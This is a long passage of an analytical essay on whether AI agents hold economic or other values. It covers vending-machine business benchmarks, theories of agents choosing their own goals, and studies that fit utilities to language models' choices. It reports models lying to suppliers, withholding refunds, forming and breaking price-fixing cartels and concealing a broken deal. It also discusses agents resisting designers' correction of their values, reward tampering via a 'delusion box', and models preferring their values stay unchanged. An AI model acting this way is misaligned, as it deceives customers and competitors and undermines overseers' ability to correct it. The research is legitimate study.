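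An agent that keeps all the money in the sharing task will get a perfect score, and so will one that always gives away half. The test can therefore show that an agent has stable values without showing that it has economic ones.

### Language models told to make money

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests whether a language model can run a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500. It sets prices, manages stock and negotiates with suppliers, some of which try to cheat it, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs scores each model by its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. As of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

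Some models have made money dishonestly. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000, according to Futurism. The website Claude World reports that the model avoided paying refunds and, at the end of the year, listed this among its successful strategies because it had saved hundreds of dollars. The model also falsely told a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, and got a 40 per cent discount. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, where several models compete at the same location, it organised a price-fixing cartel.

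Later models did not improve steadily. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, and no longer engaged in the other misconduct. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the next model, Claude Fable 5, lied to a supplier about a rival's quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. The model also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

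Claude Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with competitors, compared with 2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 for Kimi K3. It broke one with Kimi K3 and didn't mention this for a week. Anthropic's tests had found less deception in Opus 5 than in its other recent models.

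GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a cartel and then broke it, according to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026). All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol suggested that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose customers want 300 bottles a day and always buy the cheapest. Each seller makes 100 × $0.65 = $65 a day under the agreement. Sol makes 300 × $0.64 = $192 a day by undercutting the others, until they react. An agent that values only money should break the agreement if it expects to gain more before the others react than it loses in the price war afterwards.

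The instructions partly encouraged this behaviour. Vending-Bench 2 told models to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance, and the Arena told them to make more money than the other models. The Arena's aim is harsher than valuing only money, because an agent that only wants to come out ahead would give up $10 to make each rival lose $20, which an agent that values only money would not do.

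But the models weren't instructed to lie, and the instructions can't explain why models given the same ones behaved differently. Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* reports that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. So deceit was not necessary for profit, at least against that opponent. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but something other than honesty may explain the lower earnings. It also did worse on an unrelated test, and at its highest setting it had to condense its memory more than twice as often as Opus 4.7.

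These models might also behave differently with real customers, because they may have recognised the simulation and treated it as a game. The results don't show that any of them values money, since a model can follow an instruction to make money without otherwise caring about money.

### Too little interest in money

When Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a real vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office, it had nearly the opposite problem and lost money. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) recounts how the agent, called Claudius, sold engraved tungsten cubes, let staff talk it into steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), a second phase went better after the companies introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and extra roles.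 Because they made these changes together, nobody can tell which helped most.

By August 2025, Andon Labs was running seven real machines with more than $14,000 in total sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The company has since given an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. At $7,500 a month, rent alone would use up the $100,000 in about 13 months.

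Claudius is a good argument for an economic objective. Its owner wanted it to run a shop at a profit, but it gave in to customers. Similarly, the delivery robot would turn down £29 so that it could charge a battery it no longer needs. An agent with no desires of its own has no reason to spend its owner's money on them, though it still has to maintain whatever it needs to do the job.

Money is also easy to audit, so Andon Labs can rank models from different companies by their bank balances. An owner would find it much harder to check whether an agent had given the right weight to fairness or friendship. Fairness can also be wasteful, as the refused £100 and the apples lost to fines show.

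The bank balance doesn't record how the agent earned the money. Money that Opus 4.6 kept by avoiding a refund counts the same as profit from a sale. The measurement also ends after a year, so a customer who never comes back, or a fine that arrives in month thirteen, costs the agent nothing. An owner could fix part of this by measuring profit over a longer period and including legal costs.

### Rules or wider values?

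Penalties can keep an agent honest even if it values only money. Suppose that ignoring refund requests saves $300 a year and the penalty for getting caught is $10,000. The agent will pay the refunds only if it thinks the chance of getting caught that year is above 3 per cent. If the owner can't detect misconduct that often, the agent needs a rule that it follows regardless of profit, such as a ban on discussing prices with competitors or a requirement to pay every valid refund.

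Valuing more than money would not necessarily work better. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, an agent compares itself with a particular group, so the result depends on who is in that group. If Sol had compared itself only with the two other sellers, undercutting them would have been worth 192 − 192β, against 65 for keeping the agreement. With β above about 0.66, Sol would have kept the agreement out of fairness to the other sellers, and every customer would have gone on paying the price they had fixed.

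Rules also have gaps. Opus 5 started a wholesale business without being asked, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. A ban on cartels might not clearly cover this, and an agent that cares only about profit has a strong reason to look for such gaps. An agent that also cared about customers, or was committed to fair dealing, would have less reason to do so.

Rules seem the better first step against lying, price-fixing and unpaid refunds, because people already know what is wrong with these acts and an owner can check the agent's messages for them. The case for giving an agent wider values is stronger when it works in new situations with little supervision. Even then, an owner would need to know whose interests the agent counts and how much weight it gives them.

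An agent doesn't become more rational just by valuing more than money, since it can be just as consistent in paying refunds as in keeping the money. In *Rational Fools*, Sen argues against economic theory that people don't in fact pursue self-interest in everything they do, and he writes that this criticism doesn't depend on how anyone defines "rational".

Agents that value only money can still do badly by their own standard. In the public goods game, four such agents end up with 20 units each, when they would each get 28 if all contributed. However, an agent that contributed alone would get only 7. In the ultimatum game, a responder who cares about fairness can make £34, while one who cares only about money makes £1. An owner who wants only profit might therefore make a bargaining agent dislike unfair offers, and ensure that everyone it deals with knows this.

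## Can an agent choose its own goals and stay rational?

An owner who gives a bargaining agent a dislike of unfair offers decides what the agent cares about. Engineers likewise chose the set points of the simulated animals and the weights in ValuePlanner. People seem to choose at least some of their own goals, such as becoming a lawyer. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) asks how an artificial agent could do the same.

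Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, divides the task into an inner problem, how to reach a given goal, and an outer problem, which goal to pursue. The inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. To solve the outer problem, the agent needs a way to score goals, which Gershman calls a subjective function. The score depends on the agent's own state, including what it has learned, so two agents in the same place can score the same goal differently. A subjective function differs from a subjective value function, which a designer can write without letting the agent choose its goals.

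Many scores would meet this definition, so Gershman lists five things a good one should do. It should lead the agent to pursue a wide range of goals instead of repeating a few. It should favour goals the agent can achieve now, and let it move on quickly afterwards. It should reuse calculations the agent already makes for the inner problem. It should prevent self-deception, because an agent that picks its own rewards might otherwise decide that every situation is highly rewarding. Finally, it should not depend much on design choices such as whether hunger is part of the state.

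### Expected prediction error

Gershman's proposed score builds on the prediction error, which measures how much better a step turns out than the agent expected:

δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

Here V̂ is the agent's current estimate of the state-value function for the goal. The expected prediction error is the discounted sum of these errors:

U = E[ δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … ]

Nearly everything in this sum cancels. The estimate V̂(s₁), for example, appears in δ₀ with weight γ and in γδ₁ with weight −γ. Only the first estimate is left, with a minus sign, and the rewards add up to the true value V(s₀) under the agent's policy. So

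U = V(s₀) − V̂(s₀)

This holds if the estimates stay bounded and the agent doesn't revise them during the calculation.

Suppose the delivery robot has no more deliveries to make and can choose where to go. The harbour is three steps away, γ is 0.9, and each trip ends on arrival. The trip's true value is 0.9³, or about 0.73, but the robot has never been there and estimates the value as 0.2 at every point on the way.

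| Point on the route | Reward | Prediction error | After discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.02 | −0.02 |
| First crossing | 0 | −0.02 | −0.018 |
| Second crossing | 0 | −0.02 | −0.016 |
| Harbour | 1 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.583 |

The last column adds up to 0.53, which is 0.73 − 0.2. After enough trips the robot's estimate rises to 0.73, and the harbour's score falls to 0.

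A score of 0 for every mastered goal would leave the robot indifferent between a good one and a poor one. Gershman therefore also describes a mixed version, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂

| Destination | True value | Estimate | Expected prediction error | Mixed score, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour, before the first trip | 0.73 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Harbour, once mastered | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.15 |
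| Depot, long since mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Rooftop garden | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

If these were its only options, a robot that maximised value would go to the depot every day. With α at 0.2, the robot instead goes to the harbour until it has learned what the trip is worth. It would ignore the harbour from the start only if α were above about 0.76. But once it has mastered everything within reach, the mixed score ranks goals by value alone, and the robot goes to the depot every day. It keeps exploring only as long as the town contains goals it underestimates.

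Some human preferences fit this score better than they fit a wish for money. In studies that Gershman cites, people preferred payments that rose over time, even when the total was lower. Someone who valued only money would take the larger total and, if they liked rising spending, save some of it for later. In a gambling game, people's recent prediction errors also strongly predicted how happy they said they were.

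The rooftop garden example shows a weakness in the formula, because a robot that overestimates the garden stays away and never discovers its mistake. Gershman sees the same pattern in people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, who tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. The formula may describe such behaviour well, but it is a poor guide for anyone who would plan differently after a test. It also predicts that people or animals will seek information when their estimates are too low. In a 1974 experiment, pigeons gave up half their food for an option whose coloured lights signalled in advance whether food was coming, and Gershman suggests that they had underestimated its value. Unless researchers measure the estimates separately, they can fit the formula to either behaviour.

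The robot also has no clear way to know a goal's true value. If it already believed that the harbour was worth 0.73, it would have no reason to keep an estimate of 0.2. An agent that makes full use of its knowledge can't expect its own estimate to be too low. The score therefore works only if the estimate lags behind a faster forecast. For example, the robot might learn that unfamiliar places usually turn out about 0.5 better than it first thinks. Gershman mentions an existing algorithm that estimates the expected errors of individual actions, but gives no working algorithm for choosing goals. The paper also leaves open which settings would work well and whether the method could handle a vast number of possible goals.

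### Children at play

An agent can choose an odd goal and still pursue it efficiently. Psychologists call this conditional rationality, and Gershman traces the idea to Hume's view of reason as the slave of the passions. One of Gershman's examples is Bruce Masters, who set a record in 2014 by having visited 46,495 pubs.

The best evidence comes from *Not Playing by the Rules* (Chu and Schulz, 2023), which tested 38 children aged four and five. One room had a cup of pencils within easy reach and more pencils on the wall, some so high that a child had to jump for them. The other had a box of stickers at the centre of a spiral of tape and coloured dots. The experimenter asked each child to help by fetching the object in one of the rooms, and to play a game of getting it in the other.

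| Costly action | Asked to help | Invited to play |
|---|---|---|
| Took a pencil from the wall | 7 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Took a roundabout way to the stickers | 0 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Both tasks together | 7 of 38 | 25 of 38 |

The difference for pencils could be due to chance, but the combined difference is very unlikely to be. The children at play also weren't acting at random. All 13 who took a pencil from the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who took a roundabout way to the stickers kept to the spiral.

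Gershman suggests that children choose such goals because the outcomes are harder to predict and teach them more about their own skills. Chu and Schulz didn't measure what the children expected or learned, so the results support conditional rationality more than they support expected prediction error. Six children went round the spiral twice and one went round five times. These children seem more to have been enjoying a goal they had mastered than moving on from it, although they may still have been improving.

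None of the 19 children walked in a spiral when the experimenter asked for help. An economist who explains the spirals by an unchanging liking for walking in them would therefore have to add that they are worth more during play. That makes their value depend on the child's situation, as a subjective value function allows.

Conditional rationality is a modest standard, because an agent can meet it by pursuing a goal skilfully even if the goal isn't good for the agent. Gershman also applies the standard to people who go from doctor to doctor until one prescribes the drug they are addicted to.

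### Curiosity and imitation

Researchers had other ways of generating goals long before Gershman's paper. A simple form of curiosity rewards an agent for going where its predictions are poor, which can trap it in places that nobody could predict. If the robot's average error in predicting a flickering street lamp stays at 0.5, while its error for harbour traffic falls from 0.4 to 0.1, simple curiosity sends it to the lamp. A reward for learning progress, meaning the fall in error, is 0 for the lamp and 0.3 for the traffic. Gershman cites experiments in which adults and four-year-olds preferred tasks at which they were improving.

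These methods usually ignore whether a surprise is pleasant or unpleasant. A curious robot might therefore spend a lot of time learning how bad a flooded underpass is. Expected prediction error steers the robot away from such places, but a robot that has to work in the town may need to know about them.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) argues that in curiosity methods and in systems that generate their own goals, an engineered signal or generator still determines what counts as progress. *Bourbaki* (2025) describes a theorem prover that proposes its own sub-goals during a proof, but these serve the theorem it is trying to prove. According to *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), agents' methods for formulating goals remain largely specific to one domain and lack the drives that open-ended exploration requires.

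Agents could also pick up desires from each other. *The Geometry of Desire* (Antunes, Nunes and Coelho, 2014) builds on the literary theorist René Girard's idea that people want things because someone they admire or envy wants them. The person they copy then becomes a rival. Suppose Ana wrongly suspects that Ben wants to buy an empty shop, and hurries to make an offer. Ben notices and starts to want the shop because Ana does. Ana's suspicion has now come true, and they may bid up the price of a shop that neither wanted at first.

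Each bid can be subjectively rational given what the bidder now wants. Consistency doesn't determine whether Ana should want the shop at all, though she might drop the desire if she knew how it began. Imitation can also be useful, since an agent that started in a bad spot can copy one that learned somewhere better. Antunes and colleagues describe only preliminary tests, in which a strategy that earned high rewards in one setting could fail in another.

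### Does the agent really choose?

Gershman concedes that one can rewrite the two-level scheme as a single ordinary decision problem. The description of the situation then includes the agent's current goal and internal state, much as it can include hunger. Going to the harbour becomes one more action, and the agent always tries to maximise a single fixed score.

The reason for keeping two levels is mainly practical. If the town has 1,000 places and any of them can be a goal, the single problem has a million combinations of place and goal. A robot that has already chosen the harbour plans over only the 1,000 places. But it may stick with a bad goal for too long, as people often do. Gershman thinks some stubbornness helps when many goals compete for attention.

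The rewriting also shows that the robot chooses the harbour but not the score that led it there. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, argue that an agent's goals determine which differences it needs to notice. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat all routes as the same until they also want a coffee on the way. It is then circular for the agent to choose goals by its values, as with Juechems and Summerfield's set points. A higher-level score breaks the circle, but *Goals and the Structure of Experience* points out that we then have to explain why the agent has that score and not another.

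In Gershman's scheme, a designer, or perhaps evolution, would have supplied the fixed score used to select the agent's goals. That seems a weak reason to deny that the agent chooses them, since people choose careers without having chosen their temperaments. A fixed score also helps explain how an agent can change goals and stay rational. The robot that loses interest in the harbour is still following the same score, and if it is sensible, it will expect its interest to fade and avoid paying for a year of visits in its first week.

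### Why a rational agent might refuse to change its values

Suppose a robot that values only money could rewrite its value function so that it valued only maps. It would judge the change by the money it expected to make afterwards, and a robot that cares only about maps won't make much. In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently intelligent agents would protect their goals for this reason. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard later proved one version of this claim, showing that for an agent he defined, leaving its own program unchanged is an optimal policy.

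Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that the result depends on how the agent evaluates its future. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the agent earns an average of 0.5 per step by playing properly but would earn only 0.1 if it stopped caring about chess. Three kinds of agent would then compare the options like this:

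| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Keep its utility | Set it to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present one, assuming it will play as before | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present one, predicting how its play will change | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent cheats by choosing values that are trivial to satisfy. The ignorant agent has no reason to cheat but might do so by accident, because it is indifferent between the options. Hibbard's result shows only that one of the best policies leaves the program alone, so it applies to ignorant agents too. Everitt and colleagues proved the stronger result that realistic agents keep choosing actions that are best by their original utility function, whatever changes they make to themselves.

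The realistic agent is the subjectively rational one because it judges by the values it holds when it chooses. Pollock refuses to enter the experience machine by the same reasoning. The hedonistic agent can still claim to be consistent if it only ever wanted to be satisfied, though this would mean it never cared about chess.

The proof also assumes that the world doesn't respond to the agent's changes to its own values. This assumption often fails among people, and it fails in the ultimatum game, where a responder known to dislike unfair offers gets better ones. If the proposer can see the change, a responder that cares only about money should, by its present values, give itself that dislike. So a rational agent can have good reason to change its values when others can see the change and will treat it differently as a result.

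An agent that protects its values also creates a problem for other people. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a mistake in its utility function. For example, the cautious robot whose −15 was a typo for −1.5 would have reason to stop its designers from correcting the number.

### Cheating without changing values

The chess agent could leave its utility function alone and instead alter the chess program to report wins. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described this kind of manipulation using a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent control its own observations, and showed that reinforcement learning agents would use it. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* treats the delusion box as a natural extension of wireheading, a term that comes from experiments in which rats stimulated their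 own brains.

Hibbard's solution, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), is to calculate utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of directly from its observations. In one example, the agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches a hidden on-off variable, which it has to infer from two variables it can see. The box would let it replace what it sees with anything it likes, but the agent stays out because its guesses about the hidden variable would get worse. At each step there is a 1 per cent chance that the usual pattern breaks, so after 50 steps without real observations, the chance of at least one unnoticed break is about 39 per cent.

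Hibbard notes that this argument does not hold in a perfectly predictable world. Once an agent there has an accurate model, it no longer needs to observe its environment, so it has no need to avoid the box for the model's sake.

Gershman's robot could try to cheat by choosing the easiest goal, which is to be where it already is. That goal is worth 1, more than a trip to the depot, so a robot that maximised value would choose it every time. But the goal's expected prediction error is 0, because the robot knows it will succeed. Gershman argues that making everything rewarding would fail for the same reason.

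That defence is weaker for the mixed score. If the robot could give itself a reward of 1 in every place for ever, the total value would be 10. Even after it had learned to expect this, the mixed score with α at 0.2 would be 2, well above the 0.57 for a first trip to the harbour. The designer can prevent this by allowing only goals of reaching a particular place, as Gershman's basic version does, but the robot then has less freedom to choose.

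Forgetting may be a more tempting way for the robot to raise its score. If it reset its estimate for the harbour to 0 after every visit, each new trip would score 0.73. Gershman answers a similar worry by saying that an agent that slows its learning will also collect less value. That answer applies here if the robot forgets the way to the harbour along with the estimate. But some reinforcement learning agents store the two separately, so a robot of this kind could reset its estimate and still know the way. The proof about realistic agents doesn't rule this out, because it covers utility functions that depend on actions and observations, while Gershman's score also depends on the agent's estimates. Metoyer's agents had a similar shortcut, since they could reset their needs to zero, and they mostly failed at their task.

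### Totschnig and Dennis

In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig rejects the view that a rational agent must keep its final goal. He uses "full autonomy" to mean the ability to decide one's own final goal. People sometimes seem to have this ability, as when someone gives up a political cause to devote their life to their family. Defenders of fixed goals reply that such people never had a clear final goal, whereas engineers can give a machine one. Totschnig accepts that this is probably true in some cases.

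Totschnig's main objection is that an agent's goals are not separate from its beliefs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superhuman machine that turns the whole universe into paper clips because its goal is to make as many as possible. The machine's behaviour depends on whether it believes a bent wire would still be a paper clip if there were no paper left and nobody to use it. Engineers could define a paper clip by its alloy, shape and size, but technical terms rest on scientific theories that can turn out to be wrong. The machine would then be as puzzled by its goal as we would be by an order to collect phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought was released by burning.

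In Hibbard's design, too, an agent whose utility function refers to John Smith's health has to match that description to something in its model, and the match can change as the model improves. So Totschnig is right that fixing the wording of a goal doesn't determine what the agent will do. But an agent that learns more about what counts as a paper clip is still trying to make paper clips, so Totschnig's claim that this is full autonomy for all practical purposes seems too strong.

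Totschnig also argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would know that a goal gets its force from an underlying value, and would drop a goal that had none. Totschnig considers this argument incontrovertible. But the argument holds only if seeing no justification for a goal would move the machine to give it up, which a follower of Hume would deny. The machine could understand why paper clips don't matter and still keep making them. Totschnig's conclusion that fear of such a machine is "unfounded" therefore seems too confident.

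Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, responds to Totschnig from a computer science perspective. Dennis agrees that machines may change their utility functions, but for different reasons. No agent has a perfect model of the world, since such a model would have to be as complex as the world. An agent could therefore change its values, but the change would be a mistake by the agent's own values.

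Dennis's other reason is more persuasive. Real systems often accept a good enough action because finding the best one takes too long. Suppose the robot takes the first plan it finds that is worth at least 9. A plan worth 9.5 that involves rewriting its values would qualify, even if another plan worth 10 would leave them unchanged. The robot would then change its values knowingly, and if time is short, its way of deciding may be reasonable.

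Dennis also doubts that an agent needs to change its utility function to be fully autonomous. A machine could have the good of humanity as its highest aim and adopt or drop lower goals as needed. For example, it could stop making paper clips once there are enough. Dennis expects Totschnig to object that the highest aim is still fixed, and replies that many people would call such a machine autonomous anyway. If people can set that aim accurately, a machine could be both autonomous and friendly, though Dennis admits that nobody yet knows how to express human values as such an aim.

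Gershman's robot has the same structure, with its score for goals at the top. With α at 0, the robot would serve its owner poorly, because that score would stop favoring parcel deliveries as soon as the robot could predict how well each trip would go. An owner who still needed deliveries could put them first and let the robot choose its own goals in the time left over.

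## Do language models have values that guide what they do?

Engineers can read and change the score that Gershman's robot uses to pick its goals, but a language model's program contains no such score. Developers train the model on huge amounts of text and then on judgements of its answers, and any values it acquires are stored somewhere among billions of numbers. The vending-machine models were following instructions, so their behaviour doesn't establish what a model would pursue without any.

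Some researchers have therefore asked models to choose between outcomes, then fitted utilities to the answers. A behaviourist could call these numbers the model's utility without further evidence, but predicting what the model will do also requires knowing whether they fit its behaviour when it isn't answering those questions.

### Fitting a utility to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. They asked each question ten times in each order, because models sometimes favour one letter regardless of which outcome it stands for.

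500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs. The researchers' default was to ask about roughly 9,000 of them, concentrating on pairs whose order was still unclear. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which the utility of an outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcome x has average utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the probability that the language model picks x over y is

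P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(k) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below k. Suppose two outcomes have averages of 1.2 and 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.32. The variances add up to 0.64, and the gap of 0.8 between the averages divided by √0.64 is 1. Φ(1) is 0.84, so the model should pick the outcome with the higher average 84 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best match all the recorded choices, and these averages are the model's elicited utilities.

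The lottery test described earlier measured the gap between two outcomes by the risk an agent would take to get the better one. The Thurstonian model measures it by how reliably the agent picks the better one, and the two measures can disagree. For example, a shopper who always takes the cheaper of two identical cans would seem, under the Thurstonian model, to care a great deal about a penny. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the measures agreed by adding lotteries to the list of outcomes and comparing each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes. The two were closer in more capable models.

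Researchers test whether the utilities describe a real pattern by leaving some choices out of the fitting and checking how often the fitted utilities predict them. Chance alone should give correct predictions about half the time.

### What the fitted utilities contained

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with 92.0 per cent accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-4o (a figure from a later version of the paper) and 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. Accuracy rose with models' scores (correlation 0.76) on MMLU, a broad exam that the researchers used as a measure of scale. Circular preferences became rarer as scores rose, and made up less than 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models.

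In larger models, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity predicted its choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This suggests that the model computes something like a utility when it reads about an outcome, though such a formula can also draw on information that the model never uses.

Many of the preferences had nothing to do with money. GPT-4o seemed to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. Larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force. They also preferred not to have their values changed, as Everitt's realistic agents would, although the researchers note that this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes.

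The most widely discussed result concerned human lives. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They first fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

where N is the number of people saved. This is the curve Bernoulli used for wealth, and it can produce large exchange rates from small differences. Suppose a is 0.5 for both countries and b is 1.15 higher for Japan. Saving one Japanese person is then worth as much as saving e^(1.15/0.5), or about ten, Americans. If a were 2, the same difference in b would give a rate of only 1.8. A rate of ten to one can therefore mean that a model cares a lot about nationality, or that it responds only weakly to the number of people saved.

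### Does the format create the preference?

Forcing a model to choose can make it look more partial than it is. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare saving lives in the same 11 countries on two rating scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale. This is not an exact repeat of the original experiment, because Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings instead of calculating exchange rates.

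They also found that trivial changes to a survey, such as reversing the order of the answers, often shifted a model's responses by more than the typical difference between countries. They conclude that models' answers are largely a product of how researchers ask the questions.

Mazeika and colleagues had already tested some variations of this kind. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the prompt, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same, but every variation still forced the models to choose one of the options.

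They also argue that models can express indifference even when they have to choose. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was listed as option A, so averaging over both orders gives an even split. It consistently took the money when the sum was $10,000, and the car when the sum was $1,000. This is a good answer for the car, but it doesn't explain the countries, where GPT-4o showed a preference when it had to choose and reported none when it could decline.

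The wording of the question also affects the answers. The original question left out what happens to the people in the option the model turns down. When a critic added that they would die, GPT-4o's exchange rate between atheist and Christian lives moved much closer to one to one. The researchers replied that they had meant each option as a piece of news, to be judged against an assumed background, but they agreed that a model doesn't have a single utility function. Letting the model reason before answering also brings the rates much closer to one to one.

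A hidden preference could still be real. Many people would say that all lives count equally but would favour their compatriots if they had to choose. Whether the preference matters depends on what the model does when nobody is asking about it.

### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this by offering seven models (DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus) their preferred outcomes as prizes. For each model, they fitted utilities to four kinds of outcome: saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species, and political policies.

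The rankings were highly coherent. Across the 28 combinations of model and kind of outcome, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889. The models also almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer.

Each model then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical failure reports, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman gave the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and once with one from the bottom third. For instance, DeepSeek V3.2 might write one essay to save 60 giraffes and another to save a single cockroach.

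Three other language models judged each pair of entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised. They read each pair in both orders and decided by majority vote. More than half of the 8,400 pairs were ties, which left 3,865 with a winner. The win rates below exclude ties, and 50 per cent means no difference.

| Comparison | Win rate of the side named first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6 |
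| Appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7 |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3 |

Promising a preferred outcome made no reliable difference for any model on any task. Telling the models to take the greatest care, however, improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

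The 51.2 per cent would be hard to interpret without the other comparisons. The judges might have been unable to tell good work from mediocre, or the models might already have been writing as well as they could. The appeal for effort rules out both explanations, because it produced entries that the judges clearly preferred. Those entries also differed measurably; for example, they were longer in three of the four tasks, and the translations were more fluent.

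The results for harmful causes are evidence against another explanation, that the models ignored anything a prompt said about sponsors. The prompts described these causes in the same kind of sentence as the other causes. In one example, the sponsor would fund research into biological weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. Some models refused, but even after Zhou and Ackerman removed those replies, the remaining entries were worse than entries written for no cause.

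The models could have written better essays but didn't, even when the prize was saving 1,000 people. Zhou and Ackerman found that essays written for preferred outcomes were no better than those written under the ordinary prompt, winning 48.6 per cent of the time, while an appeal for effort easily beat that same prompt. This counts against another explanation for why the models wrote equally well for outcomes they ranked high and low. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so an outcome with a fitted utility of −2 may still be good, and an agent with no reason to save effort should do its best whether it is saving one cockroach or 60 giraffes. However, an agent already doing its best would not have improved when asked to try harder.

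The result also didn't depend on small differences in utility or a lack of time to think. Wider gaps in utility between the two outcomes didn't reliably raise the win rate, and the essay results were similar when the models could reason before writing. Preferred outcomes also didn't reliably change scores on standard mathematics and coding tests, but this adds little evidence because appeals for effort didn't raise scores on such tests either.

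### What better writing can't reveal

The interval still allows a small effect, with preferred outcomes winning up to about 54 per cent of decided pairs. The more serious limitation is that values usually affect what an agent chooses rather than how well it performs. The delivery robot's value for charge determines whether it goes home but doesn't improve its steering on the way, so a test of its steering would not reveal that it values charge.

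Low-ranked outcomes may also affect the models' work more than high-ranked ones. The preferred side won 57.3 per cent of the time in the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps in utility. Ackerman's post about the experiment, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, explains that this result came entirely from the political policies. The models seem to have done worse work for policies they ranked low, much as they did for harmful causes.

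One reader of the post suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that the harmful causes were in the same prompts and did change behaviour, and that suspicion rarely appeared in the models' written reasoning. This is reasonable, but a model might react to the mention of biological weapons without believing that anyone would fund them.

Another limitation is that Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest frontier models because of the cost. None of the seven models that did the writing was a Claude or Gemini model, and the only one from OpenAI was small, so the results don't cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. More capable models had more coherent preferences in Mazeika's tests, and those preferences might also influence their work more.

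### Advice, refusals and games

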